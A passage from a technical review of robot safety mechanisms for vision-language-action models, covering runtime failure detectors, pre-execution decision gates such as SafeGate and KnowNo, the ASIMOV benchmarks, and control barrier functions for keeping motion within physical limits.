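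The jump from 44% to 93% also overstates the benefit of combining the detectors, because the video model alone detected 85% and 88% of failures, and adding STAC gained 3 and 8 points. Reading down the columns gives better evidence for specialised detectors. STAC's detection rate falls to 12% on the cloth and the video model's falls to 77% on erratic failures, but the pair's rate stays at 88% or above throughout.

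STAC was also faster. On unfamiliar boxes, where the failures were mainly erratic, it raised its warning after 14.7 seconds on average, compared with 21.0 seconds for the video model, in runs limited to 24 seconds. With the cloth, the video model's warnings came 12 seconds into runs limited to 13. The researchers tested the detectors on recordings, and these times apparently refer to the point in the recording, excluding the time the model took to answer. If so, the cloth warnings would have come after the time limit on a moving robot.

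The chair test is the only one on a physical robot, and it is small, with ten successful and ten failed runs. The detection rates therefore correspond to eight, nine and ten of the ten failures. A pair of detectors that finds only 74% of failures in the long run would still find all ten in about one in twenty such tests.

A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, so Sentinel does not simply look for novelty. In tests, the policy succeeded with 41% of unfamiliar boxes. Three other detectors, which measured how far the input differed from the calibration runs, raised a warning in every one of those successful runs. Treating novelty as failure would have stopped the robot needlessly each time.

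### Defining one type as the complement of the other

Sentinel's central idea is to define one category of failure as the complement of the other. Successive predictions either contradict each other during a failure or they do not, so in principle every failure falls into one of the two categories. This makes the detectors easy to combine. Nobody has to weight them against each other, a step that could require recorded failures, and they can run at different speeds.

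In principle, the definition covers every failure, but it assigns all those without contradictory predictions to the video model, which mainly judges progress. Suppose a household robot waters the plants from a bottle of bleach. Its movements are consistent, the video shows it going from pot to pot on schedule, and bleach looks like water, so neither detector would be likely to raise a warning. Agia and colleagues concede that erratic and task progression failures may not cover every case, and they suggest adding categories or subdividing the existing ones.

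### The cost of adding detectors

More categories mean more detectors, and each brings its own false alarms. If n detectors are independent and each raises a false alarm in a share p of successful runs, the share of successful runs with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten detectors each have a 5% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, a robot that stops at every warning would interrupt about 40% of the runs that were going well (1 − 0.95¹⁰). That figure would rise to 50% if no two false alarms ever fell in the same run, and fall to 5% if all ten detectors always raised false alarms in the same runs. Sentinel's results on erratic failures are close to what independence would give. Its two detectors had false alarm rates of 6% and 9%, which would combine to 14.5%, and the observed rate for the pair was 13%.

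To keep the total false-alarm rate of ten independent detectors at 5%, a developer must hold each to about 0.5%. The conformal formula then requires at least 199 successful calibration runs instead of 19. The thresholds also rise, so each detector misses more failures. Joint calibration, which sets the thresholds for the combined false-alarm rate, would avoid some of these losses, and Agia and colleagues name it as future work. The extra detectors help even less if they tend to miss the same failures.

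### VLA-FAIL

Drawing dozens of predictions at every step takes a lot of computation with a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes two less computationally demanding detectors for VLAs that have been fine-tuned (trained further) on particular tasks.

Their counterpart to STAC compares the unused end of the previous prediction with the start of the new one, using a single prediction each time. It divides the difference by the arm's speed, because a disagreement of one centimetre matters more during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one. The result goes into a moving average that gives 90% of the weight to the past, so a single change of plan has little effect but persistent disagreement raises the score.

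The other detector replaces the video model with a measurement inside the VLA. It reads the network's features, the values just before the last layer, and calculates how far they are from their usual range in the fine-tuning data:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current set of features, μ is their average in the fine-tuning data and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary and which vary together. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for more if the feature hardly changed in the fine-tuning data. The software calculates the distance separately for each predicted action and uses the largest. It also gives the VLA the same random starting numbers every time, so that only a change in the robot's observations or instruction can change the features.

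This division differs from Sentinel's. The feature detector looks for unfamiliar internal states, whether or not the robot is making progress. It is related to the novelty measures that raised many false alarms in Sentinel's box test, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar state does not always lead to failure.

VLA-FAIL was tested on two models, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion. Each controlled a real robot in six tasks, including precise work with blocks and long sequences in a toy-like kitchen, with roughly 80 runs per policy. A larger simulated test, LIBERO-Plus, added disturbances to tasks the models had already been trained on. Neither test measures performance on entirely new tasks.

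The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of failures detected. The figures for the real tasks are averages of the published results for each task.

| Test | VLA | STAC | Action consistency | Feature distance | Both new detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six real tasks | π0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
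| Six real tasks | X-VLA | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LIBERO-Plus | π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of the two detectors is reliable across tasks. The averages do not support this for accuracy, since action consistency alone scores slightly higher than the pair in every row. The pair did score higher on some tasks, such as X-VLA with a drawer, where it scored 0.91 against 0.83 for action consistency alone. With π0.5 in the kitchen, it scored 0.74 against 0.99, because the feature detector was weak there and its errors counted as much as the other detector's correct warnings.

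The pair's clearest advantage is faster detection, which appeared only with X-VLA. The researchers measure detection time as a fraction of the run and count a missed failure as 1. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the pair averaged 0.18 and action consistency alone averaged 0.27. With π0.5, the figures were 0.47 and 0.46. Earlier warnings can therefore make up for a second detector's false alarms, but this depends on the model it monitors.

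STAC's scores range from 0.45 to 1.00, which suggests that results for one policy are a poor guide to results for another. VLA-FAIL also needs much less computation, adding about 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136, and it needs no recorded failures. But it can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction, because both the features and the actions can stay consistent. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a video model to catch such failures, as in Sentinel, and warn that robots near people cannot rely on VLA-FAIL alone for safety.

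### VLA-TuG

A detector that identifies the type of failure could help a guardrail choose between stopping, retrying and calling a person. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called VLA-TuG, a single small network that reads the VLA's internal values at every step. It outputs a failure score and probabilities for ten failure types, including failed grasps, wrong objects and lack of progress. One detector can therefore distinguish types of failure that would otherwise be divided among separate detectors.

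Unlike Sentinel and VLA-FAIL, VLA-TuG has to learn from recorded failures. Gemini, a vision-language model, labelled the time and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run. The published scores therefore depend on Gemini's labels for when each failure began. In training, the developers leave out everything after that moment, because a cup already on the floor shows that a run has failed but does not help to predict the next drop.

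Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the warning comes no later than the start of the failure. Their score, out of 100, is the average percentage of failures detected in time as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised warnings at random at the start of runs would score 20. Below, "seen" means new runs of tasks in the training set, and "unseen" means tasks outside it. SAFE is an earlier detector, from 2025, that also learns from a VLA's internal values. The version used here is recurrent.

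| Test | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE, unseen | STAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 17.5 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 28.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 28.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | not tested |

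LIBERO-10 is a set of ten simulated tasks. The researchers blocked part of the camera's view in half of its runs to produce enough failures. LIBERO-X has 218 more varied tasks. The real robot performed eight tabletop tasks in 399 runs, 254 of which failed. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 was the VLA in the LIBERO-X and real-robot tests.

VLA-TuG's scores fall sharply on unseen tasks in every row. The paper's headline gain of up to 30% over the strongest learned competitor is relative and comes from the new-skills test, where the difference is 9 points. On the real robot, VLA-TuG scores 25.8 on unseen tasks, not far above the 20 for random warnings. STAC's low scores partly reflect the measure, since Agia and colleagues designed STAC to detect failures as they happen, not before. STAC also had only ten predictions per step here.

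The calibration is more ambitious than STAC's. The user sets two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early-detection rate β. A procedure called Learn-then-Test then checks candidate thresholds against both successful and failed calibration runs. It accepts a threshold only if the evidence supports both targets with 90% confidence:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 0.9

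If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none, so the developer learns before deployment that the detector cannot meet the targets. Like STAC's guarantee, this one assumes that later runs resemble the calibration runs, but it also covers missed failures.

On LIBERO-X, the researchers repeated the calibration in 14 experiments with different held-out tasks or random settings. The procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of them, depending on the targets. When it returned one, the threshold met both targets every time on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of these cases and the early-detection target in 57 to 90%. One of the ordinary conformal methods, which always returned a threshold, met the false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of experiments on seen tasks and in at most 21% on unseen ones.

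The figure for seen tasks is consistent with conformal theory, which guarantees a rate only on average over calibration sets. The comparison also favours VLA-TuG, because it leaves out the experiments in which Learn-then-Test returned no answer. Even so, a false-alarm target that is missed in 14 to 60% of cases on unseen tasks is a weak safeguard for a robot that meets new tasks in every home.

The two targets also give a lower bound on the probability that a warning is correct. If q is the share of runs that fail, then

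P(failure, given a warning) ≥ qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)α)

Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58 to 71%, but about 58% of their LIBERO-X runs failed, so random warnings would be correct about 58% of the time. The bound would be much lower for a reliable robot. With α = 20% and β = 60%, it is 75% if half of all runs fail but only 3% if one in a hundred does. A user who sees more than thirty false alarms for every correct warning will probably start to ignore them.

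In demonstrations, a warning from VLA-TuG led to a correction in time. A simulated robot was about to drop a bowl into the wrong compartment of a drainer when the software paused it and moved the gripper towards the correct side. The VLA then continued successfully. These are individual examples, and the researchers leave systematic testing of such corrections to later work.

The type predictions are less convincing on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues report how much the predictions improve on always naming the most common type, with every type counting equally. On LIBERO-X, the improvement is up to 149% on seen tasks and 79% on unseen ones. The published frequencies imply that seven types remained after the researchers merged the rare ones, so always naming the same type scores 14%, and the improvements correspond to scores of about 36% and 26%. On the real robot, with five types, VLA-TuG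 scores about 54% on seen tasks. On unseen tasks it scores about 22%, against 20% for always naming the same type, so a guardrail that used these predictions to choose between a retry and a call for help would usually respond to the wrong kind of failure.

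## Checking plans before the robot acts

Sentinel, VLA-FAIL and VLA-TuG all monitor a robot while it carries out its task. If a language model plans the task in advance, software called a decision gate can also check for danger before the robot moves. In some designs, the gate receives only the user's command and a description of the scene, not a finished plan. It then approves, rejects or asks the user a question. A wrong approval can injure someone, and a wrong rejection makes the robot useless for that task. Asking avoids both errors but takes up the user's time. Designs differ mainly in where the gate gets its rules about what is dangerous.

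### SafeGate's hazard analysis

Obi and colleagues call their gate, released in April 2026, SafeGate. It examines a command before the planner has written anything. A language model receives the command, a description of the room and the people in it, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and a statement of what the robot can lift, sense and do. It then looks for four kinds of hazard:

- physical, such as burns and cuts
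- psychological, such as fear or a loss of privacy
- operational, where the task exceeds the robot's limits
- consequential, where a harmless action leaves a danger behind, such as a box on the stairs

The model searches for each kind three times, first with the command alone, then with the room added, then with the user profile as well, which gives twelve cells to fill in. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the command alone should be enough to identify the risk of scalding. The room might add a toy on the floor that could make the robot spill the cup. In the last search, the model has to list what it doesn't know about the daughter, including her age, because its prompt requires it to flag unknown properties instead of assuming they are safe.

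The resulting report gives each hazard a severity, a confidence level and a judgement on whether the robot can prevent it. It also marks each missing fact as critical or not. The software then matches every hazard to a template from the hazard library and fills in the people and objects involved, here the daughter and the cup.

### From report to decision

Ordinary program code, with no language model, makes the decision. It goes through these rules in order and applies the first one that fits:

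1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
2. Ask the user if the report leaves open whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Ask for a new template if a hazard has none.
4. Ask the user if a critical fact is missing.
5. Ask the user if the model was unsure about a hazard of critical severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

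If the report contains no hazard that triggers an earlier rule, the coffee command stops at rule 4. The software asks for the daughter's age and repeats the analysis with the answer.

The same report always produces the same decision, so an engineer can trace a refusal to a particular rule. But a hazard the language model overlooks triggers none of the first five rules. A smaller gap is that rule 1 applies only to hazards rated high or critical, although Obi and colleagues state that every hazard in an authorised command is preventable. A moderate hazard that the robot cannot prevent does not block authorisation if it has a template and raises no open questions.

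### Task safety contracts

For an authorised command, the software combines the conditions from the matching templates into a task safety contract. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot if they are met. A contract for handing coffee to the daughter might require the robot to keep the cup upright, hold it until she has a grip, and stop if a toddler comes within reach.

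The planner, a language model, receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan. Because it can ignore the contract, a verifier then works through the plan without moving the robot. At each step, the verifier tracks where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are hot or sharp and how far away people are, and uses Z3, a program for solving logical constraints, to check the plan against the contract. If the plan still breaks the contract after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.

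During execution, a monitor checks the contract against the current scene before and after each action. A violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt.

### Missed hazards and needless refusals

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The commands covered manipulation, navigation and assistance, in tasks of varying length. For comparison, they gave the same information to two language models with a single prompt, and ran two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

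| Method | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous commands met with a question (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot ask |

The 46 follows from the published percentages, which account for 229 commands instead of 230.

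SafeGate missed none of the unsafe commands and held back six safe ones (7%), rejecting two and asking about four. GPT-4o alone also missed none but held back 40 safe commands, so SafeGate's structured analysis prevented 34 needless interruptions with the same model. At a rate of 7%, a household that gives fifty safe commands a day would still be interrupted three or four times. Zero misses in 100 is also statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

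The results for ambiguous commands are harder to reconcile with the claim of zero misses. The researchers define the right response to these commands as asking for more information, but SafeGate did so for only 13 of the 46, while GPT-4o alone did so for 42. Obi and colleagues call this selective and say SafeGate authorised commands it could resolve by reasoning, though they concede that its deferrals need further work. They don't say how many of the remaining 33 it authorised. Any that turned out to be dangerous would not be among the missed hazards, which include only commands labelled unsafe. SafeGate's advantage over GPT-4o therefore comes partly from asking less often, including when it should have asked.

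In a separate test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated household scenarios, including ten in which the command left out essential information. This fits poorly with the result of 13 out of 46. However, all 30 were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have done equally well. The researchers also tried the contracts and the runtime monitor on a physical robot, but report only qualitative results. The strong figures are therefore for the gate, and there is little evidence yet for the contracts. They also wrote the first version of the hazard library and contributed the test commands, so an independent test set might include more hazards that no template covers.

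### Rules derived from the command or the scene

SELP extracts constraints from the user's command. RoboGuard, by Ravichandran and colleagues, instead starts with general rules written by people and uses a language model to turn them into logical constraints for the current scene. In a warehouse, "keep exits clear" might become "never put a pallet in front of door 3". The developer doesn't need to know where the doors are, and the robot can use the same general rules in another building.

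SELP derives its constraints from the command, so they cannot cover hazards that the command leaves out. "Bring the bottle to the person" gives SELP nothing to turn into a constraint, although the bottle might hold a cleaning product. This is why SELP let through all ten of the simulated commands with missing information. RoboGuard let through 28 of the 30 scenarios overall. Obi and colleagues attribute this to its prewritten rules not covering hazards that come from missing facts or later consequences.

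These results don't show that deriving rules from a scene is a bad method. Obi and colleagues note that SELP assumes the command is safe and addresses only the planning that follows. Sinha and colleagues cite RoboGuard as a defence against malicious prompts, which is a different task from spotting an innocent request with a dangerous result. SafeGate also derives hazards from the scene. Its advantage is that it can detect a hazard outside its library and stop, whereas a system with fixed rules has nothing to trigger a stop when none of them applies.

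### Written principles and the ASIMOV tests

Rules can also stay in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of principles, called a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt. Anyone can read and edit the list without translating it into logic. But the model may misapply a principle, and no solver checks the result. The researchers therefore built a benchmark, ASIMOV, to measure how well different constitutions work. Automatic amendments raised one constitution's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, leaving about one answer in five wrong.

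*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark. The new version, ASIMOV-2.0, contains 319 text scenarios and 287 generated videos based on injury reports from American hospitals, plus 164 generated images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. In one text scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to alert the grandmother. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge how the action would change the risk. Human raters supplied the reference answers.

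| Question | Material | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | Text | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| How does the proposed action change the risk? | Text | 74% correct for the best models |
| How severe is the likely injury after the action? | Text | 66% correct for the best models |
| Which objects can this robot handle within its limits? | Images | Limits violated in 38.6% of cases by the best model, 75% by the worst |
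| When is the last chance to intervene? | Video | Within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

A decision gate depends most on the second question because it has to judge a proposed action, and the best models got that question wrong about a quarter of the time. They scored considerably higher on knowledge of hazards than on judging what to do about them. Scores on the images were worse still, though the researchers designed the images to be difficult and included at least one forbidden object in each. Smaller models generally scored lower than larger ones, which matters for a robot that has to run its gate on board without waiting for a distant server. More reasoning before the answer helped models of all sizes but added further delay.

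The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests whether a model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Careful Judge* (2026), a study of when AI systems should consult people, used 1,437 of ASIMOV-Agentic's queries: 641 on physical limits, 396 on ambiguous instructions and 400 on whether the VLA can perform the task.

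*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, so the 2025 scores no longer reflect current models. The new results come from the developer's own evaluations. Good results on ASIMOV-Agentic also would not show that a robot has an independent gate, because the benchmark tests whether the model directing the robot refuses unsafe actions. Kim and colleagues want one mechanism to propose a plan and a separate one to approve it.

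In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences. The longer tasks are closer to what a gate has to assess, because a plan can be dangerous even if each of its steps looks harmless.

### Turning uncertainty into a question

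SafeGate relies on a language model to say which missing facts are critical. KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), uses probabilities instead. The planner generates several possible next steps as a multiple-choice list and assigns a probability to each. The software keeps every option y for which

p(y) ≥ 1 − q

where q comes from conformal calibration on tasks with known correct answers. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

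Suppose calibration sets the cut-off 1 − q at 0.2 and someone asks for "the bottle from the fridge". If the planner gives water 0.55, juice 0.35 and salad dressing 0.10, the robot asks whether the person means water or juice. If the planner gives water 0.90, the robot fetches the water. The developer chooses how often the options above the cut-off must include the right one, say in 95% of tasks. This guarantee has the same limits as Sentinel's false-alarm bound. If the planner spreads its probabilities too widely, the robot will still meet the target but will ask more questions.

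KnowNo measures uncertainty about which action is correct, which may have little to do with whether the action is dangerous. If a user clearly asks the robot to put a blanket on a space heater, the planner may give that option a confidence score of 0.99, and the robot will not ask for help. Sinha and colleagues warn that uncertainty alone is unlikely to capture every safety-critical situation. They add that too many questions can overwhelm the people answering them and cause delays.

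*CATWAY* (2026) adds refusal as a third option and chooses among executing, asking and refusing according to the cost of each mistake. A simplified version with invented costs shows the principle. Let p be the probability that a command is safe. Executing an unsafe command costs 100, refusing a safe one costs 10, and a question always costs 1. The expected costs are

execute: 100(1 − p)  refuse: 10p  ask: 1

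The robot should execute the command if p is above 0.99, refuse it if p is below 0.10, and ask in between. If the user finds questions more annoying and the penalty for asking rises to 5, the robot should execute above 0.95 and refuse below 0.50. The designer has to assign a numerical penalty to an injury, which is uncomfortable, but setting a gate's single threshold by hand makes the same trade-off implicitly.

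All of this requires accurate probabilities. If the model assigns a 0.99 probability of being safe to commands that are safe only 95% of the time, executing them carries an average penalty of 5, five times the penalty for asking in the first version. The way a system measures confidence can also change how often it has to ask. *Careful Judge* compares two confidence measures, direct and inferred, on another safety test, iSafetyBench. With a target risk of 2.5%, one method's rate of consulting people was 28 percentage points higher with direct confidence than with inferred confidence, while its risk was only half a point lower. With a target of 10%, the difference in consultation rates shrank to 3.7 points. A poor confidence measure therefore adds the most questions when the safety target is strict, as it would be for a robot near children.

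### Predictable motion and personal preferences

Kim and colleagues also give the decision gate responsibility for human-centred safety. Their monitoring layer is supposed to assess whether people can predict the robot and trust it appropriately, and whether the plan fits their preferences. This makes sense for preferences that the gate can check against a plan. For example, if someone doesn't want the robot in the bedroom at night, the gate can reject a plan that would send it there.

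Predictability is harder for a gate to check from a written plan. Sinha and colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects once they know the goal, from legible motion, which reveals the goal as early as possible. If two cups stand side by side, a straight reach towards the left one is predictable. A reach that swings out to the left is more legible, because the observer can rule out the right-hand cup sooner. The written plan, "pick up the left cup", is the same for both. To tell them apart, the gate would need the arm's planned path and information about what this particular person expects.

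There is very little evidence that any gate can do this. Kim and colleagues concede that perceived safety is subjective, varies between people and changes as they get used to a robot, and that existing human-centred methods cannot provide hard guarantees. Sinha and colleagues say it is an open question whether robot foundation models can produce legible or predictable motion at all. SafeGate counts fear and loss of dignity as hazards, but its published results do not report them separately from burns and falls.

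*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports finding no benchmark that scores how well physical robots fulfil the intentions of real users over repeated sessions. It recommends recording how many questions a robot asks, how well it keeps to people's preferences and how it handles corrections and interruptions. Simulation may be a poor substitute for physical tests. *LEASH* (2026), which presents a safety layer for robots directed by foundation models, reports that physical robots struggled to balance their task with human collaboration, although they proceeded smoothly in similar simulated scenes. It calls this the Human-Presence Gap. The decision gate has been proposed as the mechanism responsible for human-centred safety, but there is almost no data yet on whether it can provide it.

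### What a plan check misses

A plan that was safe when the gate approved it can become dangerous ten seconds later if a person walks into the robot's path or the cup slips in the gripper. Kim and colleagues leave such disturbances to the action gate. SafeGate's runtime monitor covers some of them, but it checks the contract only before and after each action. If "carry the coffee to the bedroom" is a single action that takes fifteen seconds, a child can run up and be scalded between two checks.

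A planning model that monitors the robot during execution helps only with slower events. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed once the area was clear. But the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average in a test of locating when an event happens in a video, enough to miss a collision at close range. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about earlier Gemini Robotics models, cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

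The gate also depends on the scene description. SafeGate can ask about a gap it detects, such as an unknown age or an unlabelled bottle. It would not ask about a child hidden from the camera behind the sofa, or about a bottle of bleach that the perception software has labelled water. The contract would then be logically correct and the verifier would approve the plan, because both rely on the same false description. Some facts are beyond the robot's sensors. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot that cannot smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it. Other facts depend on memory. If someone loosened a jar's lid an hour ago, lifting the jar by its lid is now dangerous, although the jar looks the same.

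Other harm becomes apparent only when the robot moves. "Pour the coffee" does not specify how fast, and pouring too quickly can splash someone's hand. The action gate can be given a speed limit or a keep-out zone to prevent some of this harm, but only if somebody has recognised the risk in advance. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes them with its grip. They also warn that a robot can write an acceptable plan and then do something else. A gate that checks only the plan would approve that plan and leave the action gate to catch any unsafe movements.

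## Keeping motion within physical limits

An approved plan doesn't specify how fast the arm moves or how close it comes to someone's hand, so the action gate has to determine both many times a second. Several recent action gates for VLAs use a control barrier function, which converts a boundary in space into a limit on the robot's next command.

### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

The designer starts with a function h of the robot's state x. It is positive while the robot respects a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state for which

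h(x) ≥ 0

For a robot that has to stay 0.3 m from a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus 0.3 m. A gate that waited until h reached zero would act too late, because the robot would still be moving towards the wall. The gate instead limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

With α = 1 per second, a robot that has 1 m to spare may approach the limit at up to 1 m/s. With 10 cm to spare, it may move at up to 10 cm/s, and at the limit it may go no further. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves the set. A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer and brake harder at the end.

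At each step the gate receives a requested command, u_req, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h

If the requested command meets the condition, the gate passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest permitted command. AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* presents, needs only 0.36 milliseconds per step for this calculation on a powerful graphics processor.

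So far the command has been a velocity. If it sets a force or an acceleration instead, it has no immediate effect on dh/dt, and the condition gives the gate nothing to adjust. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, use an established extension that also constrains higher derivatives. For acceleration commands it reads

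d²h/dt² + α₂ dh/dt + α₁ h ≥ 0

with suitably chosen constants. The robot must then also start slowly enough. A robot that is 40 cm from the wall and rushing towards it is inside the original safe set, but it may already be unable to brake in time.

### A person and a wall

Each hazard normally gets its own function h and its own condition. Suppose a robot on a straight rail is at the 1.0 m mark. A person at 0.4 m is walking towards it at 0.5 m/s, and the robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from them. A wall is behind the robot at 1.5 m, and the robot has to stay at least 0.3 m from it. Let v be the robot's velocity towards the wall and α be 1 per second.

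| | Person | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 0.6 m | 0.5 m |
| Required distance | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| h | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| dh/dt | v − 0.5 | −v |
| Condition on v | at least 0.4 m/s | at most 0.2 m/s |

The robot still respects both distances, yet no velocity satisfies both conditions.

The conflict is a real warning. The robot may only stand between 0.9 m and 1.2 m, and the person's approach shortens that 30 cm stretch by 50 cm every second, whatever the robot does, so the stretch will be gone in 0.6 seconds. Raising α to 2 per second would remove the conflict for the moment, because the robot would then need a speed of at least 0.3 m/s and could use up to 0.4 m/s. But the conditions would conflict again 0.1 seconds later. In this example the conflict always begins 1/α seconds before the space runs out, so a larger α only shortens the warning time.

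Running two separate filters in sequence would hide the problem. Suppose the controller commands the robot to stand still. The person filter raises the velocity to 0.4 m/s, and the wall filter then lowers it to 0.2 m/s. The person comes within 0.5 m after about 0.3 seconds. If the wall filter runs first, it leaves the command unchanged, and the person filter then raises the velocity to 0.4 m/s, which takes the robot into the wall's margin after about half a second. In either order, the last filter sets the final velocity, and its log records that it met its own condition at every step.

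A single optimisation with both constraints has no solution, so the designer must decide what the robot does when the solver finds none. An automatic stop would not help here, because the person would come within 0.5 m of the stationary robot after 0.2 seconds. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) describes slack variables, a common remedy in optimisation programs that combine safety with stability, which let the solver violate a constraint in return for a penalty. A designer who sets a higher penalty for violating the person's distance than the wall's at least decides in advance which limit gives way. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 requires the same kind of decision for conventional safety functions that trigger conflicting reactions.

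### Compatible constraints

Constraints are compatible in a given state if one command satisfies all of them. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) points out that having a valid barrier function for each hazard does not ensure this. On the rail, the robot could easily satisfy either condition alone.

Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames prove compatibility when each controlled quantity, such as a coordinate of the gripper, has fixed lower and upper limits. The rail example shows why. If the person stood still at 0.4 m, the robot could move at any speed from 0.1 m/s towards the person to 0.2 m/s towards the wall. The width of that range is α times the length of the permitted stretch, so it is positive whenever the upper limit lies above the lower one. Under the theorem's assumptions, the optimisation always has a solution, and the solution does not jump as the state changes.

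The theorem requires as many independent commands as controlled quantities, so that the robot can control each quantity separately. It doesn't apply to the walking person, whose approach moves the lower limit and adds 0.5 m/s to the velocity the robot needs. Cohen and colleagues also say that their results do not yet account for limits on the commands. The solution guaranteed by the theorem can therefore require more acceleration than the motors can deliver.

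Mousavi, Tan and Ames include such limits. Testing whether constraints are compatible in one state is easy, but a robot passes through infinitely many states, and a test at a few of them can mislead. One of their examples has a single state variable x and a command u between 0 and 10:

| x | u must be at least | u must be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |

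An engineer who tested only x = 0 and x = 3 would find a permitted command at each point and miss the conflict that lies between them. The paper gives three tests that use the corners of a region to show that the constraints are compatible everywhere inside it. The easiest to picture checks whether one command satisfies every constraint at every corner. If the constraints also curve in the right direction, that command works throughout the region. Engineers can run these tests before the robot operates, but a failed test is inconclusive because the region may contain a conflict or the test may just be too strict.

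When a robot's motors are weak, the region in which a designer can guarantee safety may be small. In SafeSpace, Ong and colleagues join several such regions so that the robot can move between them. They can guarantee this only under an extra condition, which they call conjunctive compatibility, and they demonstrate the method in spacecraft simulations. The paper also distinguishes respecting every limit now, which is all the robot on the rail can do, from being able to keep respecting them. ShieldVLA's value function is based on the same distinction.

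Another way to guarantee a permitted command is to keep one in reserve. In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026) put a safety layer beneath a vision-language model that directs a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The layer simulates many short movements and executes the best one that meets the barrier conditions throughout. If none does, it applies a backup command. The safety theorem assumes that a valid backup exists in every safe state, and they show that zero velocity qualifies in their model, which assumes that the robot can stop instantly and evaluates clearance on the current map. The model does not cover cases like the person on the rail, where zero velocity is the wrong command.

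### From the model to the machine

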